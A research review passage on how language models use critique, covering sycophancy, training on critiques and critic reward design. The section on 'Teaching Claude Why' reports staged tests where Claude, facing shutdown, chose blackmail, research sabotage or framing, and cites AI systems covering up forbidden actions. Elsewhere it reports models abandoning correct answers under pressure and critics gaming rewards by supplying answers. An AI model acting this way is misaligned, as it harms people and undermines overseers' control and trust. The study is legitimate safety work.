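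Even when models had solved a problem themselves, they rejected the correct solution in 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of cases. A model's skill at the problems did not reliably predict how often it would confirm a correct solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems but confirmed only 70.5% of the correct solutions. Apostolakis and colleagues did not ask a neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general readiness to find fault. Some doubt was also reasonable, because a professor's opinion and an answer key both count as evidence.

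Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a stricter control, replaying the same conversations with eleven models, with and without the user's objection, and counting only the extra changes of answer that occurred with the objection. They put arithmetic questions to six of the models, and two of these responded to objections in different ways that a simple count of changed answers would miss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to recalculate. It showed numerical working in 15% of its replies when nobody objected and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections, and roughly nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave way without working anything out, and when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

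A model that keeps its answer after one kind of objection may change it after another. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini's answers shifted by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by less than 5 when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering a different one.

How much a model can write before it answers again may affect whether a challenge that gives no reasons does more good than harm. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) replied to small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" on questions with four options. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. A model that accepted every challenge and guessed among the other three options would correct a third of its wrong answers and lose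 all its right ones, so Qwen3-4B did much better than guessing.

Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that it corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The challenge then changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B with long replies gains 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, or 5.7 points. The challenge helps only if the starting accuracy a is below c ÷ (c + k), which is 76% here. A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose, so it must abandon a smaller share of them to gain. On an easier test, where it started at 85.9%, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and still gained.

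Other results are less encouraging. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that lost accuracy when it was told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It lost 3 to 4 points at an early stage of training and about 9 points after training on preferences between answers. The model could see its previous answer but not the reasoning behind it, which may have made a correct answer harder to defend.

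Explaining the reasons behind a critique makes a correct critique more useful and an incorrect one more harmful. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model that could see its earlier answer abandoned 1.9% of its correct answers after an incorrect note with no rationale, and 20.5% when the note included a false rationale. A correct note led it to fix 23.3% of its wrong answers without a rationale and 71.4% with a true one.

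It is hard to train a model out of deference without also making it less able to accept correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between yielding to a user who offers nothing new and changing an answer in response to evidence, and warns that suppressing the yielding can also impair the response to evidence. Lee saw something similar after altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it answered without reasoning. One setting reduced the rate at which the model abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the rate of corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that treats good and bad changes of answer as separate outcomes, so that training need not reward or punish a model merely for changing its answer.

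### How far the likeness to students goes

Models revise what a critique mentions, like students who change only what the teacher has marked. When Lee and colleagues disclosed half of each checklist, the models dealt with those items and struggled with the rest. Over five attempts without feedback, the share of problems on which Gemini 2.5 Pro met every requirement rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%. When it could see the whole checklist, but not which items it had missed, the share reached 75.8%. Like the students in Taiwan whose teacher underlined their errors, the model could make many of the repairs once it knew where to look. Bowden's student, however, left unmarked passages alone to protect his B, a motive the model did not have.

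Near-identical second drafts also resemble student revision in that training may produce both. Sommers thought that schooling had taught her inexperienced writers to revise narrowly, and Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuning did much the same to Gemini. But a model that sticks to its draft probably doesn't do so out of an author's attachment. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, a bare note had 22.3 points less effect on the model when it saw its own earlier reasoning and answer, and 22.2 points less when the same text was presented as another participant's solution.

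Models' deference to critique is harder to interpret. Students often do what a teacher asks because the teacher will grade the paper. Training on human approval may give models a similar habit, and the chemistry model's larger losses after preference training are consistent with this. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests another cause. When a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's stated belief, models agreed with the source more often than with the user. At least some apparent flattery may therefore come from a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt.

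A strong model is least like a student when it revises well. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes models that played students with a particular misconception and received feedback on it. Some of the feedback addressed a different misconception, and some was generic. The stronger models usually corrected their answers anyway, by solving the problem again. A student who receives the wrong comment has to guess what the teacher saw and may make the draft worse, but a strong model can treat almost any comment as a signal to start over. Its good revision may therefore not depend at all on the content of the critique.

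## Whether training on critique improves work done without it

A strong model can sometimes revise well without using what the critique says, so a good revision is weak evidence that the model will learn anything from training on it. Song and colleagues measured the learning directly by scoring their model's unaided first answers. The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and the critic was Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model with about 30 times as many weights. They told the critic to check the answer step by step, give concrete hints in under 200 words, and end by stating whether the answer was correct.

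The clearest results come from three kinds of puzzle. Each knights-and-knaves puzzle had five islanders, so there were 32 possible answers. In Binary Matrix, the model had to give each cell's distance from the nearest zero in a small grid of zeros and ones. In Shortest Path, it had to find the shortest route through a grid with obstacles, or report that no route existed. Song and colleagues generated 20,000 puzzles of each kind and kept 200 for the test. The table shows the share the model solved without a critique.

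| Training | Knights and knaves | Binary Matrix | Shortest Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Reward for the first answer only (single-turn) | 37.3% | 12.5% | 38.5% |
| Reward for the first answer and the revision (two-turn) | 35.2% | 95.0% | 38.4% |
| Two-turn training with self-distillation | 80.2% | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| Two-turn training with feedback modelling | 88.0% | 97.8% | 90.5% |

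With 200 test puzzles, chance could easily explain the difference between 37.3% and 35.2%, but not the gains of more than 40 points from self-distillation and feedback modelling on two of the puzzles.

The model's scores with a critique show that it had learned something from two-turn training. On knights and knaves, it solved 35.2% of the puzzles alone and 63.6% after a critique, a gap of 28 points. After feedback modelling, the scores were 88.0% and 91.0%, a gap of only 3 points, because the model already solved most of the puzzles alone. On Shortest Path, the gap fell from 45 points to 7.

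Results on Shortest Path also suggest how a critique can help where a reward does not. During single-turn training, the model kept answering that no route existed, whatever the grid. That answer earns some reward because it is right whenever the obstacles do block the way, but a model that always gives it never tries one that would earn more. This may be why single-turn and two-turn training ended at almost the same score. In one example from training, the critic told the model that the cell below was open and that it had given up too early, and the model's second answer was correct.

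### Why two-turn training was enough for Binary Matrix

On Binary Matrix, two-turn training reached 95.0%, while single-turn training reached only 12.5%. Song and colleagues overlook this gap when they summarise the two methods as performing about equally well on first answers. Self-distillation and feedback modelling added less than three points to the two-turn result.

The critiques may not have caused the difference. Before training, the model solved 0.1% of these puzzles both on its first attempt and after reading a critique. Each update used 256 first attempts, so single-turn training would at first have produced a correct answer only about once every four updates. Two-turn training gives the model nearly twice as many attempts, and that alone may have started the learning. On knights and knaves and on mathematics, Song and colleagues tested a bare verdict in place of the critique, but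 they did not test this on the puzzle discussed here. Their results table also gives a single score for each method, with no spread across repeated runs, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

Once the model had begun to succeed, what it learned from revising clearly carried over to its first answers. This may be because counting steps to the nearest zero works the same way on both attempts, and no stock answer earns a reward as "no route exists" does in Shortest Path. That explanation is a guess, and it does not account for knights and knaves, which has no such stock answer either. But the result shows that a model can sometimes learn to work without critique even when the training objective does not require it.

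### Smaller gains in mathematics and in other kinds of writing

For mathematics, Song and colleagues trained the model on either DAPO, a collection of 17,000 problems, or DeepMath, which has 103,000 generally harder ones. They tested it on MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, averaging its scores over 32 attempts. For writing, they trained it on LitBench, a collection of stories, and tested it on new story prompts and on WritingBench, which has about 1,000 tasks in fields such as law, finance, education and advertising. Other models graded the writing out of ten.

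| Test (training data) | Untrained | Single-turn | Two-turn | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
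| WritingBench (LitBench) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On MATH500, the two methods beat the better of the reward-only methods by two to six points. On AIME, the largest gain is about one problem in 30. After feedback modelling on DAPO, the model still solved far more of MATH500 with a critique (77.1%) than alone (56.7%), so it had not learned to find many of those answers by itself.

Song and colleagues think the gains were larger on puzzles and stories because those tests closely resembled the training. The kind of mistake may matter too. Puzzles of one type tend to produce the same few errors, much like the errors with "a" and "the" in the experiments on English articles. But the critique of a mathematics problem may concern a single faulty addition, which teaches little about the next problem. Tayal and colleagues note that it is still unclear when verbal feedback makes training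 more efficient or improves the resulting policy.

Gains are also smaller on other kinds of writing than on stories. Self-distillation raised scores by 4.6 points on stories and 1.0 on WritingBench, though the two tests use different grading instructions, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Feedback modelling scored 6.39 on WritingBench, barely above the 6.29 for plain two-turn training. Some WritingBench tasks are literary, so even these gains may come partly from tasks similar to those used in training.

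Song and colleagues also tried Feedback Descent, a method that uses feedback to rewrite the model's instructions without changing its weights. It scored 8.25 on stories, almost as high as feedback modelling, but 5.30 on WritingBench, below the untrained model's score. Advice that improves a story probably does not suit a legal or financial text. But the method used only 20 training examples, so a larger set might have produced more general advice.

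Predicting the critique worked better than imitating the revision on the puzzles and, for the most part, in mathematics. This loosely resembles Lundstrom and Baker's finding that beginners learned more from writing comments than from using them. However, the model was learning to reproduce another model's comments, and for writing, imitating the revision worked better.

### What the text of the critique added

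The text of the critiques contributed something to the gains beyond the effect of a second try and a verdict. Song and colleagues tested this by repeating self-distillation with a bare verdict in place of the critique. The model's first answers ended up less accurate than with full critiques on both MATH500 and knights-and-knaves puzzles.

It is less clear that the critic helped by criticizing. Song and colleagues print three critiques from training, and two of them contain the whole answer. In the Shortest Path example, the critic listed every cell on the route, and the learner had only to turn the list into directions. In a mathematics example, the critic pointed out an addition error and wrote the correct sum, 56,841, which was the final answer. Jiang and colleagues masked final answers in their experiment to prevent this. The critic was 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the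 improvement may have come from copying a stronger model's solutions. A comparison with a learner trained on the critic's own solutions would show how much, but the main comparison does not include one.

The third critique, of a knights-and-knaves answer, is closer to what a good teacher might write. It pointed out that the learner had assumed one islander was truthful without proof, and suggested testing assumptions for contradictions. In its revision, the learner went through the islanders' statements one by one, repeatedly wrote that it could not yet decide, and gave the correct solution without deducing anything. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, self-distillation would train the learner to imitate this revision. The example comes from early in training, and the high scores later suggest that such lucky revisions did not dominate.

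After training the model with feedback modelling, Song and colleagues also had it criticise and revise its own answers for up to five rounds, with no outside critic. It improved more than models trained without feedback modelling, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds for all the models.

### Critiques compared with corrections

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, asked whether a model learns more from being told what was wrong than from being shown the right thing to do. They worked with agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions. In one set of tasks, the agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes them according to written policies. In the other, WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online store for an item that fits a request and buys it.

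The students were three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. The largest Gemma, with 31 billion weights, was the critic. Each student attempted every training task 16 times, and the critic reviewed each action. When it found a mistake, it wrote a one-sentence explanation in the first person, then the action the student should have taken. A typical explanation would be "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation."

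Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning keeps the student's mistake in the conversation and adds a fixed message, which says that a coach has flagged the action and asks for an explanation and a better action. Training then makes the student more likely to reply with the critic's sentence and corrected action. The student also trains on its own correct actions, at a tenth of the weight. In the test, the student works on new tasks without a coach.

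Zeng and colleagues compared this with training on the correction alone, training on the critique alone, and the more usual method of replacing the mistake with the correction. The table gives the percentage of new tasks each student completed.

| Student | Untrained | Correction alone | Critique alone | Critique and correction | Correction in place of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer service** | | | | | |
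| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 52.1 |
| **WebShop** | | | | | |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 | 31.6 |

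Training on the critique alone beat training on the correction alone in all eight settings, by 5.0 points on average. Much of that average comes from one setting, Nemotron on WebShop, where the difference was 17.7 points; the other seven averaged 3.1. Adding the critique to correction-only training gained 7.1 points on average, while adding the correction to critique-only training gained only 2.1.

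The tests had 60 customer-service tasks and 100 WebShop tasks, so several of the individual differences could be chance. If the two kinds of training were equally good and the comparisons were independent, critique training would come out ahead in all eight about one time in 256. The comparisons are not independent, because the students share the same test tasks and critic, but the consistency is still fairly persuasive.

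The result is surprising because the students trained only on critiques never practised the right action at the points where they had gone wrong. One explanation is that a reason applies to more cases than an action does. When a student has skipped verification, the correct action might be to ask a particular customer for a booking number, but the critique's sentence about verification applies to every customer.

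A critique can also give away the correction. An agent that reads "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color" hardly needs to be told what to do next. An appendix raises a more serious doubt. It describes the critique as the critic's analysis, which the critic was instructed to end with the word "Instead" and the corrected action. Unless Zeng and colleagues removed this ending, the students in the critique-only condition were trained on the corrections, although the main text says they were not.

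When the 31-billion-weight Gemma was the student, it learned from its own critiques, which it had written with access to information it lacked while doing the tasks. It improved by 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 on WebShop. The benefit therefore cannot come entirely from copying a stronger model, a possibility that Song and colleagues' experiments do not rule out.

### Whether longer targets could explain the gain

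A critique followed by a correction is longer than a correction alone, and length affects how much an example counts in training. Zeng and colleagues minimise

L = −Σ w Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | q, earlier tokens of y)

Here q is the conversation up to that point and y is the target, the text the student learns to write. The weight w is 1 for a flagged action and 0.1 for one the critic approved. The inner sum runs over the tokens of the target, so a longer target contributes more to the total.

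Leaving out the critique changes the balance between learning from mistakes and repeating what already worked. Suppose that a correction takes 10 tokens and a critique with a correction takes 35. Without the critique, the approved actions count for 3.5 times as much relative to the flagged ones, which is roughly like raising their weight from 0.1 to 0.35. Zeng and colleagues found that raising this weight to 0.5 in the full method lowered the smallest Gemma's customer service score by 7.2 points and Nemotron's by 5.6. They used 0.1 for every condition and do not report trying other weights for corrections alone, so the corrections-only condition may have been at a disadvantage.

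Length is a poor explanation of the Gemma results, but it may have contributed to Nemotron's very large gain on WebShop. If length were the main cause, critiques should help most where corrections are shortest. Corrections are probably shorter on WebShop, where each is a single command such as "click[Next >]", than in customer service, where one may be a message to the customer or a command with several details. But for the three Gemma students, the advantage of the critique over the correction was smaller on WebShop, at 2.8 points, than in customer service, at 4.0. Nemotron showed the opposite pattern, with 17.7 points on WebShop and 1.7 in customer service.

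The form of the training target is another possible cause of the WebShop result. The agents were instructed to reason about the page before choosing an action, but the corrections contained only the action. Training on corrections may have made students less likely to reason first, while training on critiques gave them practice in putting their thoughts into words.

A fairer comparison would put an irrelevant sentence of the same length in front of each correction, such as a critique of a different mistake. If the relevant critiques still did better, their content would have to be the reason. Zeng and colleagues report no such control, so their 5-point figure is best read as the combined effect of the critique's content, length and form.

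### What the critic needs to know

The critic in these experiments had more information than the students. In customer service, it had the reference actions that solve the task, the criteria for success and the customer's hidden instructions. On WebShop, it had the name of the product the agent was meant to buy, but had to justify its criticism using only what was on the agent's screen. A teacher with an answer key does the same when writing comments for a student who doesn't have the key.

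Zeng and colleagues repeated the customer-service training for the three smaller students with a critic that lacked this information. Success fell by 12.4 points for the smallest Gemma, 7.4 for the next, and 2.6 for Nemotron, an average of 7.5. The detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake mattered less. When the critic kept the task information but was given only a bare request to judge each step, success fell by 2.7 points on average and did not fall for Nemotron.

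Critiques and corrections from a critic without the task information never did clearly better than corrections alone from a critic that had it. The scores were 34.2% against 37.0% for the smallest Gemma, 44.7% against 49.3% for the next smallest, and 57.7% against 57.6% for Nemotron. In these experiments, then, whether the critic was right mattered at least as much as whether it gave reasons. Yen and colleagues found a similar result for revisions, where critiques from a critic without the grading criteria helped no more than starting again.

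The loss of 7.5 points can't be attributed to the quality of the critiques alone, because the same critic also decided which actions were mistakes and wrote the corrections, and it probably did both less well without the information. To separate these effects, a researcher could keep the informed critic's verdicts and corrections and have an uninformed critic write only the explanations.

### Learning from mistakes or from an expert's example

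A developer with a strong model could also skip criticism and train the student on complete examples of the expert's work. Zeng and colleagues tried this with the three smaller students, and their success rates on WebShop fell to between 15% and 19%. The students had learned to search like the expert but not when to stop, so they kept looking at products until they ran out of turns.

In customer service, training on expert examples worked slightly better than training on critiques and corrections for the two small Gemma models, but worse for Nemotron. Both Gemma models did best with an equal mixture of the two, reaching 53.7% and 60.1%. Critique and demonstration can therefore complement each other, though the best mixture depends on the model being trained.

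Zeng and colleagues also tested how well each kind of training prepares a model for reinforcement learning. They used reinforcement learning to train three versions of Nemotron on the customer-service tasks: one with no preparation, one that had imitated the expert, and one that had trained on critiques. The imitation version earned higher rewards on the training tasks than the unprepared version, but did no better on new tasks. The critique version did about 5 points better on new tasks than either. The researchers suspect that imitation had taught habits specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks.

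After a second round of critique training with new attempts and critiques, all four student models improved on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average. In customer service, the two small Gemma models improved slightly, while Nemotron and the largest Gemma got worse.

Zeng and colleagues also counted the mistakes the critic would flag before and after training. For Nemotron on WebShop, the number fell from 6.0 to 2.7 per attempt. But when the critic could replace each flagged action with a better one, the trained model succeeded less often than the untrained one (75% against 81%). The two small Gemma models showed the same pattern on WebShop. Zeng and colleagues think the remaining mistakes were ones the critic missed, and that these did more damage. The models may have learned partly to avoid the mistakes this critic flags, but they also learned more than that, since their success without the critic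 rose substantially.

### Comments applied too widely

A user who writes "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" does not want the model to drop emojis from messages to friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied whether models respect such limits. They used a small model, Mistral 7B, and 100 comments that were each meant to apply only in some situations. They wrote half of the comments themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other half.

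Their method, C3PO, turns one comment into training data that shows when the comment applies. One example is the comment that specific Python questions should get code without explanation. GPT-4 first lists the kinds of requests to which the comment might apply. It then writes relevant requests, such as one for a basic queue in Python, and similar requests to which the comment doesn't apply, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. Unrelated requests, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, come from a general collection. Mistral answers all the requests, then revises only its answers to the relevant ones to follow the comment.

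For the relevant requests, training uses pairs of answers. Let y₀ be the original answer, y₁ the revised one and π_ref the model before training. The loss for a pair is

L_pref = −log σ( log [π(y₁ | x) ÷ π_ref(y₁ | x)] − log [π(y₀ | x) ÷ π_ref(y₀ | x)] )

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the revised answer gains more probability than the original one, compared with the model before training. On its own, this loss places no limit on what happens to other requests. Stephan and colleagues therefore add two terms that train the model to repeat its original answers wherever the comment does not apply:

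L = L_pref(relevant) + λ₁ L_repeat(unrelated) + λ₂ L_repeat(near misses)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The table compares this method with simpler ones on two scores. The first is 1 if the model follows the comment much better than before on relevant requests, and 0 if nothing has changed. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed on other requests, where 0 is ideal.

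| Method | Followed where relevant | Changed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, with original answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Training on pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The model followed the comment best when it was in the prompt, but its answers to many unrelated requests also changed, even though the prompt told it to apply the comment only where relevant. Training on pairs alone did worst, changing answers more where the comment did not apply than where it did. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out where the comment applied, but all count where it did not. C3PO had the best balance, although the model followed the comment less closely than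 with prompting. When Stephan and colleagues tried a stricter way of protecting the old behaviour, the model followed the comment much less.

They also added together the weight changes from two separately learned comments. Across ten pairs, the model followed both comments about as well as it had followed each alone. That is encouraging for a user with several preferences, but a few pairs are weak evidence of what happens when dozens of comments accumulate.

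GPT-4 decided where each comment applied and also graded most of the results, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4. Newer models may judge the scope of a comment better than this one did. These comments were also standing instructions about future work. A critique of a particular answer, such as "your second step assumes what you want to prove", seldom states where else it applies, so the model has to work that out. Examples of what to leave alone seem to help with such critiques too. When Zeng and colleagues removed the approved actions from Nemotron's training, it did 7.1 points worse, apparently because it then saw only mistakes.

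### Lessons that do not spread far enough

Training can also change a model's behaviour on cases like those in the training data and hardly anywhere else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged dilemmas. In one, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. Across three such tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

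They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which Claude behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an added instruction asking Claude to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly and within the rules. They removed the instruction before training. Claude declined the harmful option in both sets of responses, but in the second it more often explained its decision in ethical terms. Training on the second set brought the rate down to about 3%. The result was similar when every set had 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

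A third set of data, less like the test, consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice without taking any action itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice reduced harmful choices to around 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases did. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader automated audit. Training directly on test-like cases improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in the audit, a result close to what is called surface compliance in students.

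Training on the advice worked only when Claude had revised it first. Claude drafted a response, reviewed the whole conversation against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and then rewrote the response. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the review and rewrite, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no training on the problem. So the unfamiliar kind of task was not enough to produce the gain without the better answers that came from revision. This supports the idea behind training on revisions, which Scheurer and colleagues and the Constitutional AI researchers had used earlier.

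This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of critique. The reasons were part of the answers the model learned to write, and nobody compared these answers with others that had the same content but lacked a critic's comments on the model's mistakes. The comparison between advice and test-like cases also changed several things, including the task, how Claude generated the responses and the amount of revision. The comparison between 15% and 3% is cleaner because the type of dilemma stayed the same, but the added instruction may have changed more than the reasons Claude gave.

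Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with material that contained no examples of advice. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not fully understand why these methods work, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models.

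Seven months later, a colleague was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, frequently fails to carry over to new situations. Attempts to shape Claude's character had often affected its behaviour only in a narrow range of contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

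The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered a limited set of situations. Lindsey's post sets out a research team's priorities and doesn't test critique either, and the training it discusses includes much besides written comments. It still gives a reason for caution about the results from puzzles, customer service and online shopping, where models were tested without critique on the same kinds of tasks they had trained on. A model that has learned from critiques to verify a customer's identity might not check a patient's identity before changing a prescription.

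## How critics and graders are trained and what goes wrong

Most of the critics described so far were strong models that followed written instructions, and some had access to the correct answers. A developer without such a critic can train one. Deciding which critiques to reward is difficult because grading thousands by hand is slow, so researchers usually judge a critique by the quality of the work that follows it.

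### Rewarding a critic for successful revisions

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to critique computer programs. A second model, whose weights stayed fixed, wrote a program for a competition problem. The critic then wrote several critiques of that program, each with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the program was correct. The second model revised its program once for each critique, and test software ran each revision. A critique received a reward of 1 if its revision passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training made the critic more likely to produce the critiques that scored above the average for that program.

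Both models began as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba programming model. Before reinforcement learning, the critic was trained on critiques it had written while able to see the test results. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, 7.9% of the first programs passed. One critique from the untrained critic raised this to 8.4%, and one from the critic after only the first stage of training did no better. After reinforcement learning, one critique raised it to 11.8%, and three successive critiques raised it to 15.2%. An untrained critic that could see the test results also reached 11.8%, so training had roughly made up for not seeing them.

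As with SCoRe, much of the benefit came from turning fewer correct answers into wrong ones. After the practice stage, critiques led to repairs on 3.5% of the problems but broke correct programs on 3.0%. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 4.7% and 0.9%.

This reward does not check the critic's verdict, and Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that critics trained with it can remain poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They tried three versions of the reward on school mathematics problems. Two of them, which rewarded the correctness of the revision and its improvement over the first answer, produced overcautious critics. These critics seldom caused a right answer to be changed to a wrong one, but they did not get much better at correcting wrong answers. It makes sense that the two versions had similar results, because the critic does not write the first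 answer, so subtracting that answer's reward lowers the score of every critique of it by the same amount.

The third version gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. It produced overaggressive critics, as one would expect when a critic loses so little reward for spoiling a right answer. With all three rewards, the critic became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

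Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic is rewarded only for a correct verdict on the first answer. The second stage keeps that reward, adds one for a correct revision, and penalises the critic for departing from what it learned in the first stage. For a model with about seven billion weights, they report gains of 9.0% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.7% on others.

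### Advice in the middle of a task

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes Caddie, a method for training a critic to advise an agent partway through a multi-step search for information. The system stops an agent with fixed weights at a random step in a task. The critic reads everything so far and writes 16 alternative critiques, each with an analysis and some advice. The agent then continues from the same point once with each critique, and a critique earns a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds at the task. After training, the agent decides for itself when to consult the critic, up to three times per task.

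The main test was MuSiQue, whose questions require the agent to combine two to four facts. The agent searched either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia. With the supplied passages, a small agent, Qwen3-4B, answered 21.6% of the questions correctly on its own and 46.9% with the trained critic, a gain of 25 points. Before training, the same critic added less than two points, so being able to ask for advice explains little of the gain. With the much larger Kimi K3 as an untrained critic, the agent reached 29.1%.

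The critics had trained only with Qwen3-4B, but they also helped other agents. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Agent | Passages, alone | Passages, with Caddie | Wikipedia, alone | Wikipedia, with Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 41.6 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 55.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 51.0 | 20.1 | 26.3 |

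With the supplied passages, the three new agents gained 9 to 13 points. With Wikipedia, two of them gained less than one point, well within the margin of error. On new kinds of task, the critic trained with Wikipedia raised the average score of both agents tested on web research and on customer service for a shop and an airline, though some of the gains were small. The critic trained with supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%.

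Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the small agent directly on MuSiQue, without a critic. It then scored 49.7% with the supplied passages, slightly more than the untrained agent scored with Caddie. Adding the existing critic raised the trained agent's score by only 2 points, but a new critic trained with the improved agent raised it by 14. A critic apparently learns, in part, to compensate for the weaknesses of the agent it trains with. The untrained agents may have shared enough of those weaknesses for the advice to carry over.

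### Critics that write out the solution

The method went wrong in step-by-step mathematics. After a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the other model to follow.

A small example shows why the reward favours this. Suppose the critic writes four comments on an algebra problem, and the system tests each one several times. Two comments give general advice, and after reading either one the other model succeeds 60% of the time, since it still has to do the algebra. The third comment contains a complete, correct solution and the fourth a complete, wrong one, and the model copies both. The average rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 1 and 0, and the group's average is 0.55. Each advice comment scores 0.05 above that average and the correct solution scores 0.45 above it, so training reinforces the correct solution nine times as strongly as either advice comment and makes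 the wrong solution less likely.

At this point, solutions get a slightly lower reward than advice on average, because half of them are wrong. But each update also teaches the critic to solve problems. Once more than 60% of its solutions are right, writing them out gets a higher reward than giving advice. The maximum reward is 1, so a critic whose solutions are always right and always copied cannot gain anything by going back to advice.

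A critic that supplies solutions has become a solver, like a teacher who takes over a student's text, and it may have nothing useful to offer on a problem it cannot solve. The other model's success rate still rises, so a researcher who looked only at the revisions would conclude that the critic was improving. A policy trained on those revisions would mostly be imitating the critic's solutions, and the critiques in Song and colleagues' experiments already raise this doubt.

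When a task requires searching, the critic is less able to complete it for the agent, because it often lacks the necessary facts. This can still happen, though. Polezhaev and colleagues instructed the critic not to complete the task, but the reward did not enforce the instruction. In one web research task, the agent had to find a paper's title, and the critic told it to return the final answer and supplied the title. The agent had already found that title in its search results, so the critic may have helped mainly by telling it to stop looking.

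### Critics weaker than the model they criticise

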